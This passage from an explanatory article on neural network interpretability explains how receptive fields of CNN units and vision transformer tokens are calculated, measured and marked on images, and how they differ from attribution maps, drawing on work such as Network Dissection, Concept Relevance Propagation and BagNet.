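Other methods search directly for a graded mask. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* notes that Fong and Vedaldi's preservation method looks for a sufficient region but lets the mask take any value from 0 to 1 at each pixel. In the seven-pixel network, the mask with the least total visibility that keeps 80% of the value is (0, 0, 0, 0.93, 1, 0, 0) for input A and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0.55, 0, 0) for input B. These masks put pixels 4 and 5 in the right order, but their values measure how visible each pixel is, not how much it contributed. Pixel 2 gets 0 for input A even though it contributed 3, because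 the mask reaches 80% without it.

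## How is a receptive field calculated and marked on an image?

The term "receptive field" comes from neuroscience, where it originally meant the area of the body's surface in which a stimulus could trigger a reflex (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*). In an artificial network, a researcher can calculate a unit's receptive field from the architecture, or measure the part of it that noticeably affects the unit. The calculated field can be about three times as wide as the measured part, so the caption of a marked image should say which one the outline shows.

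### Size and position of the theoretical field

The size of a theoretical receptive field depends on two numbers for each layer. The kernel size k is the width of the filter in cells, and the stride s is the number of cells the filter moves at each step. For a unit in layer L, the side of the field in pixels is

r = 1 + Σₗ₌₁ᴸ (kₗ − 1) × Πᵢ<ₗ sᵢ

The product of the strides of all the layers below layer l is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells in layer l's input grid. A filter of width k spans k − 1 of these distances, so layer l adds k − 1 times that distance to the field. In the seven-pixel network, both layers have k = 3 and s = 1, so the second-layer unit has a field of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels, from pixel 2 to pixel 6.

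The scene-recognition network that Zhou and colleagues studied has the architecture of AlexNet, one of the first modern deep convolutional networks. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe its layout in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. It has five convolutional layers, with max pooling after the first, second and fifth. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, and the formula treats the window as a filter. With AlexNet's standard settings, the calculation goes as follows:

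| Layer | Kernel size | Stride | Distance between input cells | Added to the field | Side of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 11 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 × 8 = 32 | 51 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 163 |
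| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 195 |

A larger stride in an early layer makes every later layer add more to the width of the receptive field. If pool1 had a stride of 1 instead of 2, the field at pool5 would be 107 pixels wide. A deeper network can therefore have a smaller field if its strides come later. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, give 899 pixels for ResNet-34 (34 layers) and 427 for ResNet-50 (50 layers). They attribute the difference to ResNet-34 using stride 2 earlier inside its blocks.

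Marking the field on an image also requires its position. For an input of 227 × 227 pixels, the pool5 layer has a grid of 6 × 6 units, and the fields of neighbouring units lie 32 pixels apart, the product of all the strides. AlexNet adds borders of zeros around some of its feature maps, so the first field starts 64 pixels outside the image. If columns and pixels are both numbered from 0, the field of a unit in column j runs from pixel 32j − 64 to pixel 32j + 130. The fields in columns 2 and 3 lie entirely inside the image and are 195 pixels wide. Only 163 pixels of this width lie inside the image for columns 1 and 4, and only 131 for columns 0 and 5. The marked region for a corner unit is therefore much smaller than for a central unit, although both units have the same weights.

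Marking the receptive field of a unit in a fully connected layer is uninformative, because the unit receives input from every position in the layer below and its field is therefore the whole image. The same is true of units in most vision transformers from the first attention layer onwards.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues) describes a way to find the field without the formula. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation with a rule that ignores weights and pixel values, so each unit divides its relevance equally among the units connected to it in the layer below. Any pixel that ends up with relevance above zero is in the field. In the seven-pixel network, if the second-layer unit starts with a relevance of 1, its three inputs receive 1/3 each, and pixels 2 to 6 receive 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and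 1/9. The method also handles clipping at the edges of the image.

### The effective field

Those fractions are unequal because central pixels connect to the unit through more paths than outer ones. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) worked out how influence spreads over the field in networks with many layers. They measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the unit's value with respect to that pixel, and averaged over inputs because the derivative in a nonlinear network changes from image to image.

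They began with a stack of convolutional layers with a stride of 1, no nonlinear function and weights all equal to 1. In one dimension, filters of width 2 produce the binomial coefficients, which are 1, 2, 1 after two layers and 1, 3, 3, 1 after three. Filters of width 3 produce 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 after two layers and 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 after three. As more layers are added, both sequences approach the bell shape of a Gaussian curve.

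The argument extends to unequal weights if they are positive and add up to 1. A filter's weights can then be treated as the probabilities of steps of different lengths, and a pixel's influence is the probability that n random steps, one per layer, end at that pixel. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent steps is approximately Gaussian. In the seven-pixel network, the weights (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) already have this shape, and the middle three pixels account for 14/16, or 87.5%, of the total.

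For equal weights, the standard deviation of the Gaussian is

σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

The width of the influential area therefore grows with the square root of the number of layers n, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to n. The table shows the formula's results for filters of width 3 with stride 1, with the influential area defined as two standard deviations on each side of the centre.

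| Layers | Theoretical field | Influential width | Share of the field's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 pixels | 7.3 pixels | 66% |
| 20 | 41 pixels | 14.6 pixels | 36% |
| 80 | 161 pixels | 29.2 pixels | 18% |

In two dimensions the shares are smaller still. For 80 layers, a square 29.2 pixels wide covers about 3% of the theoretical field.

The proof assumes that every layer has the same weights, which isn't true of real networks. For random weights with an average of zero, the average derivative is also zero, so Luo and colleagues prove the result for the variance of the derivative instead. Nonlinear functions require further assumptions. In experiments with untrained networks, however, the width of the effective field grew roughly as n to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Its share of the theoretical width fell as n to the power −0.43, where the prediction was −0.5.

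Training enlarges the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a network to divide street scenes into labelled regions. The units in its top layer had a theoretical field of 505 × 505 pixels, but their effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and almost 150 afterwards. Even after training, the effective field covered only about 7% of the theoretical area, so a box around the full 505 × 505 pixels would greatly overstate how much of the image a unit depended on.

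Kim and colleagues measured nine trained ResNets on photographs of birds. They took the average value at the central position of the last convolutional stage, calculated its gradient for every pixel, discarded negative gradients and averaged the rest over many images. Then they fitted a Gaussian to the result. The theoretical field is 427 pixels wide in ResNet-50, 971 in ResNet-101 and 1,451 in ResNet-152, but the fitted standard deviation was about 60 pixels in all three. This conflicts with the prediction that the effective field grows with the square root of depth. Training and ResNets' skip connections may explain the conflict. Skip connections carry values past some layers and, according to Luo and colleagues, make effective fields smaller. The edges of the image may also distort the fits, because two standard deviations on each side of the center span about 240 pixels, and the image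 is only 224 pixels wide.

The Gaussian did not fit perfectly, because the effective fields contained a checkerboard of strong and weak pixels. Kim and colleagues trace this pattern to filters of odd width with a stride of 2. A filter of width 3 covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 count twice and pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. The pattern disappeared after they widened these filters to an even width and trained the networks further. Neighbouring pixels inside a marked area can therefore differ in influence solely because of the network's architecture.

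### The empirical field

Averaged gradients describe a unit's sensitivity across many inputs, including inputs that barely activate it. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know which area matters when a unit responds strongly. Like most studies of this sort, theirs treats a whole feature map as one "unit". They measured its field in five steps:

1. Run about 200,000 images of scenes and objects through the network, and select those that produce the highest values in the feature map.
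2. Cover part of a selected image with a random patch of 11 × 11 pixels. Move the patch in steps of 3 pixels, which gives about 5,000 altered copies of the image.
3. Record how much each copy changes the activation. The changes form a discrepancy map, with high values where the patch made a large difference.
4. Shift the discrepancy map so that its centre is at the position of the strongest activation in that image.
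5. Average the shifted maps of all the selected images.

A single discrepancy map is an occlusion heatmap for the feature map. Shifting and averaging these maps removes most of the detail specific to one photograph and leaves an area measured relative to the unit's position. Zhou and colleagues compared the scene network with a network of the same architecture trained on 1,000 types of object. The table gives the side length of the receptive field in pixels, with the spread of the measurements.

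| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

At pool1, the measured field is almost as wide as the theoretical one. At pool5, it is 37% as wide and covers about 14% of the area. The two networks learned different tasks but have nearly the same averages, which suggests that the architecture largely determines the typical size. Sizes vary widely at pool5, so the average may be a poor estimate for an individual feature map.

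As in any occlusion test, the result depends on the size of the patch. A small patch can miss evidence that appears twice, such as a pair of eyes, making the field look smaller than it is. Reporting the field's size as a single width also requires choosing a cutoff, because the values in the averaged map fade towards the edges.

### Boxes and labels

Researchers mark receptive fields mainly to find out what a unit detects. They usually collect the images that activate the unit most, outline the field in each and look for a common pattern. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) did this in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, which introduced the object detector R-CNN. R-CNN selects about 2,000 regions of a photograph that might contain an object, runs each through an AlexNet-type network and classifies it. For individual pool5 units, the researchers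 showed the 16 regions with the highest activations and drew the receptive field as a box on each. One unit responded to red blobs, and another to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

The boxes are 195 pixels wide in an input of 227 pixels, so a complete box covers 74% of the area. It excludes little of the image and does not show what inside it activated the unit. The second unit may have detected dark spots on a lighter background, which would include a dog's eyes and nose, but the boxes cannot confirm this. Girshick's *Rich Feature Hierarchies* (2014), the conference version of the paper, says that the large fields and the 32-pixel distance between them make it hard to locate objects precisely by moving the network across a photograph.

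Zhou and colleagues used the smaller, empirical fields to cut out the relevant parts of images, and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to interpret the cut-outs. Each worker saw the 60 with the strongest activations for one feature map, named what they had in common, marked those that did not fit, and assigned the name to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in three images that clearly failed to activate the feature map. Workers could submit their answers only if they had marked these three as not fitting.

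A feature map's precision is the share of images that fitted the name. About 60% of the feature maps in each layer had a precision above 75%, and the researchers analysed only these by type. Early layers had more detectors of colours and simple elements, and later layers had more detectors of objects and scenes. At pool5, the scene network had 15 feature maps for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps, each for a different kind. The object network, whose training classes include many breeds of dog, had 15 feature maps for dogs.

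Zhou and colleagues also asked why the scene network detected these objects in particular. The number of feature maps that detected an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object occurred in a collection of annotated scenes, and 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it was the most informative clue. This supports their view that the network had learned to detect objects that help to tell scenes apart. But 115 of the 256 feature maps at pool5 did not detect objects, and the researchers do not rule out that the network combines objects with textures or parts.

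### Thresholded activation maps

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replace the box with the outline of the activation itself, and the human labels with an automatic comparison. Their method, Network Dissection, works as follows:

1. Run the network on a set of images and enlarge each feature map to image size by interpolation.
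2. For each feature map, find the threshold that only 1% of its values exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Mark the region above the threshold in every image.
4. Compare the marked regions with the regions that a separate network labels as showing a concept, such as "airplane" or "head".
5. Repeat this for 1,825 concepts and give the feature map the name of the one that matches best.

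The measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

Bau and colleagues count a match only if the IoU is at least 4%. Even a good match can have a low IoU, because the fixed threshold used to mark regions selects only 1% of all pixels in the collection. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels, the IoU is at most 10%, even when every marked pixel lies within the concept. The limit is the same for a concept that covers 0.1%, because at least nine tenths of the marked region must lie outside it. An IoU near 100% is possible only for a concept that covers about 1% of the pixels.

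In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network trained on 365 types of scene, the 512 feature maps matched 51 types of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One feature map matched airplanes with an intersection over union (IoU) of 9.0%, although the training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane". The map's strongest activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet photographs with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

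The outlines of the regions in Network Dissection look more precise than they are. By the formula, a unit in that layer of VGG-16 has a theoretical receptive field 196 pixels wide, but the cells of the feature map are only 16 pixels apart. As with Grad-CAM, enlarging the map places each activation at its cell's position in the image, although what the unit responded to may be elsewhere in its receptive field.

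Some papers use "receptive field" for a region found by applying a threshold to a feature map. Li and colleagues reduce an image to 120 × 120 pixels, enlarge a 14 × 14 feature map to the same size, and hide the parts of the image where the map's values fall below an adjustable threshold. They call the visible part, such as the wheels of a car, the neuron's receptive field. Unlike a theoretical receptive field, this region changes with the image and the threshold.

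### Looking inside the field

Concept Relevance Propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, combines a crop to the receptive field with a heatmap inside it. The heatmap comes from layer-wise relevance propagation with one addition. At a chosen layer, the method keeps the relevance of selected feature maps, sets the relevance of all others to zero and continues down to the pixels:

Rᵢ = Σₖ (aᵢ wᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕ wₕₖ) × δₖ × Rₖ

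Here δₖ is 1 if unit k belongs to a selected feature map and 0 otherwise, and the other symbols mean the same as in the original rule.

The seven-pixel network has only one feature map per layer, but selecting single units shows the effect. For input A, the full heatmap is (0, 3, 0, 6, 8, 0, 0), and it splits into three parts:

| Selected unit | Heatmap | Total |
|---|---|---|
| h3 | (0, 3, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |
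| h4 | (0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0) | 8 |
| h5 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 4, 0, 0) | 5 |

Achtibat and colleagues measured how much the feature maps for fur, eyes and the snout each contributed to the class score for a photograph of a dog. Fur contributed more than the eyes did, but its relevance was spread over a large area. The eyes had the stronger colour in the ordinary heatmap because their smaller total was concentrated on few pixels.

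The method can also start from a feature map's activations, instead of a class score, to show what the map detects. Achtibat and colleagues collect the images that activate the map most strongly and crop each one to the theoretical receptive field of the most active unit. They then calculate the heatmap within the crop, smooth it, and black out the parts where the smoothed heatmap is below 40% of its maximum.

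The intermediate pictures show how much a plain crop can mislead. One set of images included a bird with a red spot on its head and a power drill giving off a blue spark. Achtibat and colleagues admit that the spot and the spark distracted them, but the heatmaps located the evidence in the stripes on the bird's breast and in thin, hair-like sparks beside the drill. In another set, a photograph of a field of flowers activated a feature map for red and orange only because of some pots near the lower left corner.

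### Weaker activations

Showing only the images that activate a unit most strongly leaves out how it responds to all the others. Gale and colleagues tested the effect of this omission with about 720,000 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. One unit in the network's first fully connected layer appears to detect Monarch butterflies, since 59 of the 60 images that activate it most strongly show one. Its precision is therefore 98%, well above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required. But the collection contained 1,241 images of Monarch butterflies, so the top 60 included fewer than 5% of them. The remaining Monarch images produced activations across the whole range, and 72 did not activate the unit at all.

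Lowering the threshold captures more butterflies, but also many images of other things. With the threshold set to best balance hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else. This is partly because only about one photograph in 580 showed a Monarch butterfly. The missed butterflies are stronger evidence against the label, because the fraction missed doesn't depend on how common the class is. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarch butterflies than in other classes.

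They also examined the feature maps with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. None reached a precision of 75%, and one had a precision of zero. The scores can still be valid, because Network Dissection measures overlap within images, while precision measures the share of one class among the images that activate the feature map most strongly. But a feature map labeled a "bus detector" can respond more strongly to many images without buses than to images with them.

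Different filters can look the same if we compare only the crops that activate them most strongly. In the first layer of a bird classifier, two filters both responded most strongly to green areas, so their top crops suggested that both detected green. When Achtibat and colleagues added red to a green patch, turning it yellow, one filter's activation fell sharply while the other's hardly changed. The network used this other filter mainly for yellow feathers.

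### Effect on the decision

A unit can respond strongly inside a marked area without influencing the class score, because later layers may give it little weight or other units may cancel it. Bau and colleagues tested the effect of units directly by setting feature maps in VGG-16 to zero and measuring how well the network could still tell a given type of scene from all others. For ski resorts, the four feature maps that lowered accuracy most when removed individually detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four, out of 512 in the layer, lowered the accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the 20 most important maps lowered it to 53.5% but hardly changed the network's accuracy over all 365 types of scene. With only those 20 left in the layer, the accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7%.

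These results show that some interpretable feature maps matter for particular classes, but they are averages over many photographs. For a single image, Concept Relevance Propagation estimates a feature map's contribution by adding up its relevance. Achtibat and colleagues also use this total, instead of activation, to select example images. The two criteria can rank inputs differently, as in a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The inputs (5, 5) activate x₁ more strongly than (3, 1), but they give an output of 0, so x₁ contributes nothing to later layers, while (3, 1) gives an output of 2.

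The choice of criterion changed the apparent role of one feature map in VGG-16. The images with the highest activations showed brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. Those with the highest relevance showed alligators, crocodiles and limousines, most of them grey. For the most relevant image, an alligator, the feature map ranked second in its layer and accounted for 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. For the image with the highest activation, an ambulance, the feature map ranked 27th and accounted for 0.8%.

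## How does a receptive field differ from an attribution map?

A unit's theoretical receptive field contains all the pixels that could affect it, while an attribution map scores each pixel in one image by how much it affected a chosen output. The table lists the main differences.

| | Theoretical receptive field | Attribution map |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which pixels could affect this unit? | How much did each pixel affect this output? |
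| Depends on | Architecture and the unit's position | Architecture, weights, image, output and method |
| Same for every image? | Yes | No |
| Same before and after training? | Yes | Usually not |
| Value of a pixel | Inside or outside | A number |
| Usual target | An internal unit | A class score |

### Inside and outside the field

"Could affect" allows for other weights as well as other images. Suppose we change both filters of the seven-pixel network from (1, 2, 1) to (1, 0, 1). The unit centred on pixel 4 then computes

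x2 + 2·x4 + x6

Its theoretical receptive field is still pixels 2 to 6, because the connections are the same. But pixels 3 and 5 can no longer contribute, whatever the input. For input A, the contribution of pixel 5 falls from 8 to 0. Being inside the field is therefore no evidence that a pixel mattered, or even that it can matter in this trained network.

Nothing outside a unit's receptive field affects the unit's value, as Luo and colleagues point out, so a faithful attribution map for that unit must be zero there. This gives a simple check on a heatmap. In AlexNet, the receptive field of the pool5 unit in the top left corner covers 131 × 131 pixels of a 227 × 227 image, or a third of the area. If a heatmap for this unit shows colour in the other two thirds, the colour comes from the method or the display.

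The gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation pass the check automatically, because all three follow the network's connections. Occlusion may fail it slightly. If we move a patch three pixels wide across input A, in the network with its original weights, the patch centred on pixel 1 also hides pixel 2. The unit's output falls by 3, so the map shows a 3 at pixel 1, even though that pixel has no connection to the unit. The 3 is the effect of hiding the whole patch. RISE fails for a different reason: it averages over random masks, so each pixel's value also includes some of the effect of everything else that was visible.

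The check is of no use for the class score of an ordinary classifier, whose field is the whole image.

### When a field is an average of maps

The distinction is less sharp for measured fields. To measure an effective receptive field, Luo and colleagues set the gradient to 1 at one unit and to 0 at all others in its layer, then propagate it back to the pixels. For a single image, this produces a gradient heatmap of the unit, and averaging these heatmaps over images gives the field. Similarly, the empirical field of Zhou and colleagues is an average of occlusion heatmaps.

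Maps must be averaged over images because a single map can be misleading about the unit in general. In a network with ReLUs, the unit's value may be 0 for a given image because no path to it is active. The gradient is then 0 for every pixel, and the map is blank. Kim and colleagues also found that the map from one image is sparse.

But the average can be wrong about every single image. For example, a unit that returns the larger of two pixels has gradient (1, 0) for the input (3, 1) and (0, 1) for the input (1, 3). Over many inputs of both kinds in equal numbers, the average is (½, ½). This fairly describes the unit, which is equally sensitive to both pixels overall, but only one pixel had any influence in each image.

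The distinction between a receptive field and an attribution map is least clear in the work of Kim and colleagues. They also averaged the gradients of the network's final output, whose theoretical receptive field is the whole image, and called the result its effective receptive field. One could equally call it an average attribution map. It contained the same checkerboard of strong and weak pixels that they had found for internal units. Some of the fine texture in a gradient heatmap of a photograph may therefore come from the network's strides rather than the photograph.

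### Does a cell stand for the pixels beneath it?

Enlarged maps such as Grad-CAM's rely on the assumption that each cell describes the part of the image directly beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this assumption crucial to class activation mapping (CAM), the method that Grad-CAM generalises. It points out that a cell usually has a very large receptive field, so far more pixels influence the cell than the enlarged map assigns to it.

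The last feature maps of the ResNet-50 classifier have 7 × 7 cells, so in an image 224 pixels wide each cell stands for a square of 32 × 32 pixels, or 2% of the area. Each cell's theoretical receptive field is much wider, at 427 pixels in the version that Kim and colleagues used. *PatchGuard* (2020), a study of defences against manipulated image patches, gives 483 pixels. The formula can produce either value, depending on which filter in a block of the network has the stride of 2. Even with the smaller value and the usual borders of zeros, 36 of the 49 cells are connected to every pixel in the image, and the others to at least 91% of them.

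An enlarged map can highlight the wrong pixel. If both filters of the seven-pixel network have the weights (0, 0, 1), each unit copies the value to its right. For input A, the second-layer units centred on pixels 3, 4 and 5 then have the values 2, 0 and 4. The enlarged map has its strongest colour at pixel 5, but the 4 came from pixel 7.

Training does little to prevent such shifts in a classifier. Many classifiers average each of the last feature maps over all positions before computing the class scores, and this average is the same wherever the evidence lies in the map. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* contrasts these classifiers with networks trained on a label for every pixel, whose training pushes each cell to describe the area around it.

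Even so, there is evidence that cells mostly describe the middle of their fields. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) replaced each 16 × 16 patch of an image with the patches from other images that had the most similar features. The replacements were reasonable matches for the centres of the fields. They would have looked like random picks from the neighbourhood if the features had lost all information about position within their large fields.

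The effective receptive field also peaks at the centre, but the peak is broad. In the Gaussian that Kim and colleagues fitted to ResNet-50, the central 32 × 32 block accounts for only about 4% of the total influence, about twice its share of the image's area. A coloured cell is therefore likely to be in roughly the right region, but the evidence may lie several cells away.

*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes a display that takes this into account. It spreads each cell's value over the image as a Gaussian fitted to the effective field, instead of interpolating between neighbouring cells. The resulting map shows its resolution more accurately. But the method still uses an average field, so if a cell responded to something near the edge of its field, the strongest colour will still be at the centre.

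The most direct evidence against the assumption comes from *FAME* (2026), which introduces an attribution method and uses it to trace individual cells back to the pixels. In IResNet34, a fairly shallow face recognition network, each cell drew on a fixed local area. In the deeper IResNet50 and IResNet101, cells at the top of the map drew on the centre of the face instead. The paper concludes that enlarged maps can lead to misleading attributions. This evidence depends on the reliability of the attribution method, and face recognition images are unusual in having nearly all their useful content in the middle. But receptive fields grow with depth, so a contrast between shallow and deep networks is expected. When a heatmap from a deep network is important, a gradient or occlusion map of its strongest cell is worth computing to see where that cell's value came from.

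### BagNet, where the three pictures meet

One way to make the assumption safe is to build a network whose late units have small fields. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, did this with BagNet. They took ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which add nothing to the field. The units of the last convolutional layer then have fields of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels on each side, depending on the version. The network works in three steps:

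1. It computes 2,048 features for each small patch of the image.
2. A linear classifier turns the features of each patch into evidence for every class.
3. The raw class score is the average of the evidence over all N patches.

For one class, with e(p) for the evidence in patch p, this means

S = (1/N) × Σₚ e(p)

Each patch is therefore the receptive field of a unit, and also a crop that the network classifies without seeing the rest of the image. Its entry in the heatmap, e(p)/N, is the patch's exact share of the class score, computed without a baseline. According to a note in *bag of local features models*, the repository with Brendel and Bethge's code, users need not cut up the image themselves, because limiting the receptive fields is equivalent to splitting the image into patches.

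The values are exact for patches but not for pixels. The seven-pixel classifier is a miniature BagNet, except that it adds its three patch scores instead of averaging them. For input A, the patches centred on pixels 3, 4 and 5 contribute 23, 17 and 20 to the class score of 60. The largest value is at pixel 3, which is black and contributes nothing; the 23 comes from pixels 1, 2, 4 and 5. In a real BagNet, the computation within a patch is nonlinear, so dividing a patch's evidence among its pixels would again require an attribution method. The values account for the raw class score but not the probability, which also depends on the evidence for all the other classes.

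The table gives the accuracy of each version. The ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the five highest-scoring classes. Brendel and Bethge plot the top-5 accuracy of the 9-pixel version but don't state the number. The last column, from *PatchGuard*, gives accuracy on ImageNette, an easier dataset with ten classes.

| Network | Patch's share of a 224 × 224 image | Top-5 accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNette |
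|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 × 9 pixels | 0.2% | plotted only | 92.5% |
| BagNet, 17 × 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 pixels | 2.2% | 87.6% | 97.2% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | no small patches | 92.9% | 99.6% |

The drop in accuracy is larger when only the model's first answer counts. On ImageNet, *PatchGuard* reports 76.1% for ResNet-50 and 56.5% for BagNet, apparently the 17-pixel version. BagNets also run more slowly, at about 155 images per second compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink their feature maps less.

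The patches with the most evidence for a class can reveal which features a BagNet uses. BagNets recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people who catch a tench tend to hold it up for the camera. They recognised book jackets mainly by text, and so confused them with T-shirts and websites that have text. In one photograph, green pieces of cucumber led a BagNet to label a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple.

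Because BagNet only averages evidence from separate patches, it ignores how the parts of an image are arranged. Brendel and Bethge note that five separate wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. This limitation also removes an ambiguity of heatmaps, because when we alter several areas more than one patch width apart, the total loss of score equals the sum of the losses from altering each area alone. A BagNet's raw score therefore can't require two patches to be present together, as the earlier classifier did, at least when the patches are far apart.

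In ordinary networks, Brendel and Bethge measured how well the sum of the separate losses predicts the joint loss. VGG-16 showed few interactions between areas more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. They also used BagNet heatmaps to choose 100 patches of 8 × 8 pixels to hide from other networks. With ResNet-50, hiding the patches chosen by the 17-pixel BagNet reduced the average probability of the leading class to 0.26. The best of four attribution methods with access to ResNet-50 itself reduced it only to 0.38. This suggests that ordinary networks rely on much of the same local evidence as BagNets, though a BagNet heatmap doesn't explain another network's decision.

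Brendel and Bethge also turned the heatmaps of the 33-pixel BagNet into crops. They set the evidence in each patch to 1 if it was above a threshold and to 0 otherwise, so that only the number of selected patches counted. At some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original. Knowing which patches favour a class is therefore often enough to choose the class, although thresholding discards the strength of the evidence in each patch.

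### Vision transformers

Vision transformers don't limit receptive fields in this way. The network represents each image patch by a token, a list of numbers that every layer updates. In an attention step, each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. From the first such step onwards, a token's theoretical receptive field is therefore the whole image, and a heatmap for it can be nonzero anywhere.

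Researchers nevertheless display what they find in a token at the position of its original patch. This relies on the same assumption as enlarged maps, but there is less reason to expect it to hold. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes its validity as unclear for transformers because they lack the translational equivariance of convolutional layers, where shifting the input shifts the feature map with it.

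Much of the recent work displays features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rewrite a token's activations h as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σₖ zₖ dₖ

Here dₖ is the direction of feature k, zₖ is its activation, which is zero for most features, and b is a constant. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) used a dictionary of 32,768 features for one version of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. On average, about 30 of these features are active in a token. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single visual concept, which single units seldom do.

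A feature has an activation at every token, so its activations form a coarse map, like a feature map in a convolutional network. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lets a user select patches in an image and finds similar examples in other images. *D-Scope* (2026), which studies transformers that generate images, finds the token with the highest activation for each feature and image, and crops a patch centred on that token's position. The crops from many images are the visual evidence for what the feature represents.

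Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, show that a crop around a feature's most active token can miss the evidence. In CLIP, a feature they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor, so the crop would have shown the floor. They traced this activation back to the input with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, and the attribution map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

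To test their maps, they started from a blank image and inserted patches of the original in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster when they ranked the patches by attribution than when they ranked them by the feature's activation. Ranking by attribution worked better across the layers, and slightly better even for features whose activations were in the expected place.

To see how common such mismatches were, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer and counted those whose most active patches did not match the attribution map. There were few before layer 9, and the share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. They acknowledge that judging this by eye is subjective. The first 100 features may also be unrepresentative, since the type of autoencoder they used tends to place more general features first. By these counts, a crop at the most active token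 usually shows the right area, but a reader can't tell from the crop alone when it doesn't.

Han and colleagues call their map for one image an "effective receptive field", although it is not an average over inputs. It is an attribution map whose target is a feature instead of a class score.

### Tokens that carry global information

Some tokens hold very little information about their own patch. Large vision transformers develop a few outlier tokens, whose lists of numbers have an unusually large norm, or overall size. According to earlier work that Ro and colleagues summarise, these tokens tend to appear in uniform areas such as the background. It is hard to recover a token's position or its patch's pixels from one of these outliers, but a single one can work well for classifying the whole image. The network seems to use these tokens to store information about the entire image.

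Ro and colleagues tested whether a patch's content makes its token an outlier. They cut two crops from each image, one shifted one patch to the right and one patch down. The patches in the shared area have identical pixels but different positions and partly different surroundings. The outliers often moved to quite different places, whereas they would have stayed on the same patches if content made them outliers.

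To measure the movement, they used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that the values in one map must move to turn it into another. If all the weight is on one patch in the first map and on a patch five places away in the second, the distance is 5. They applied it to the attention from each model's summary token to the patches, for 1,000 images and three versions of CLIP. The numbers 16 and 14 in the names are the patch width in pixels, and the last version uses larger images.

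| Model | Movement, ordinary tokens (patches) | Movement, outlier tokens (patches) | Features classed as global |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 29% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 15% |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 1.5 | 5.2 | 32% |

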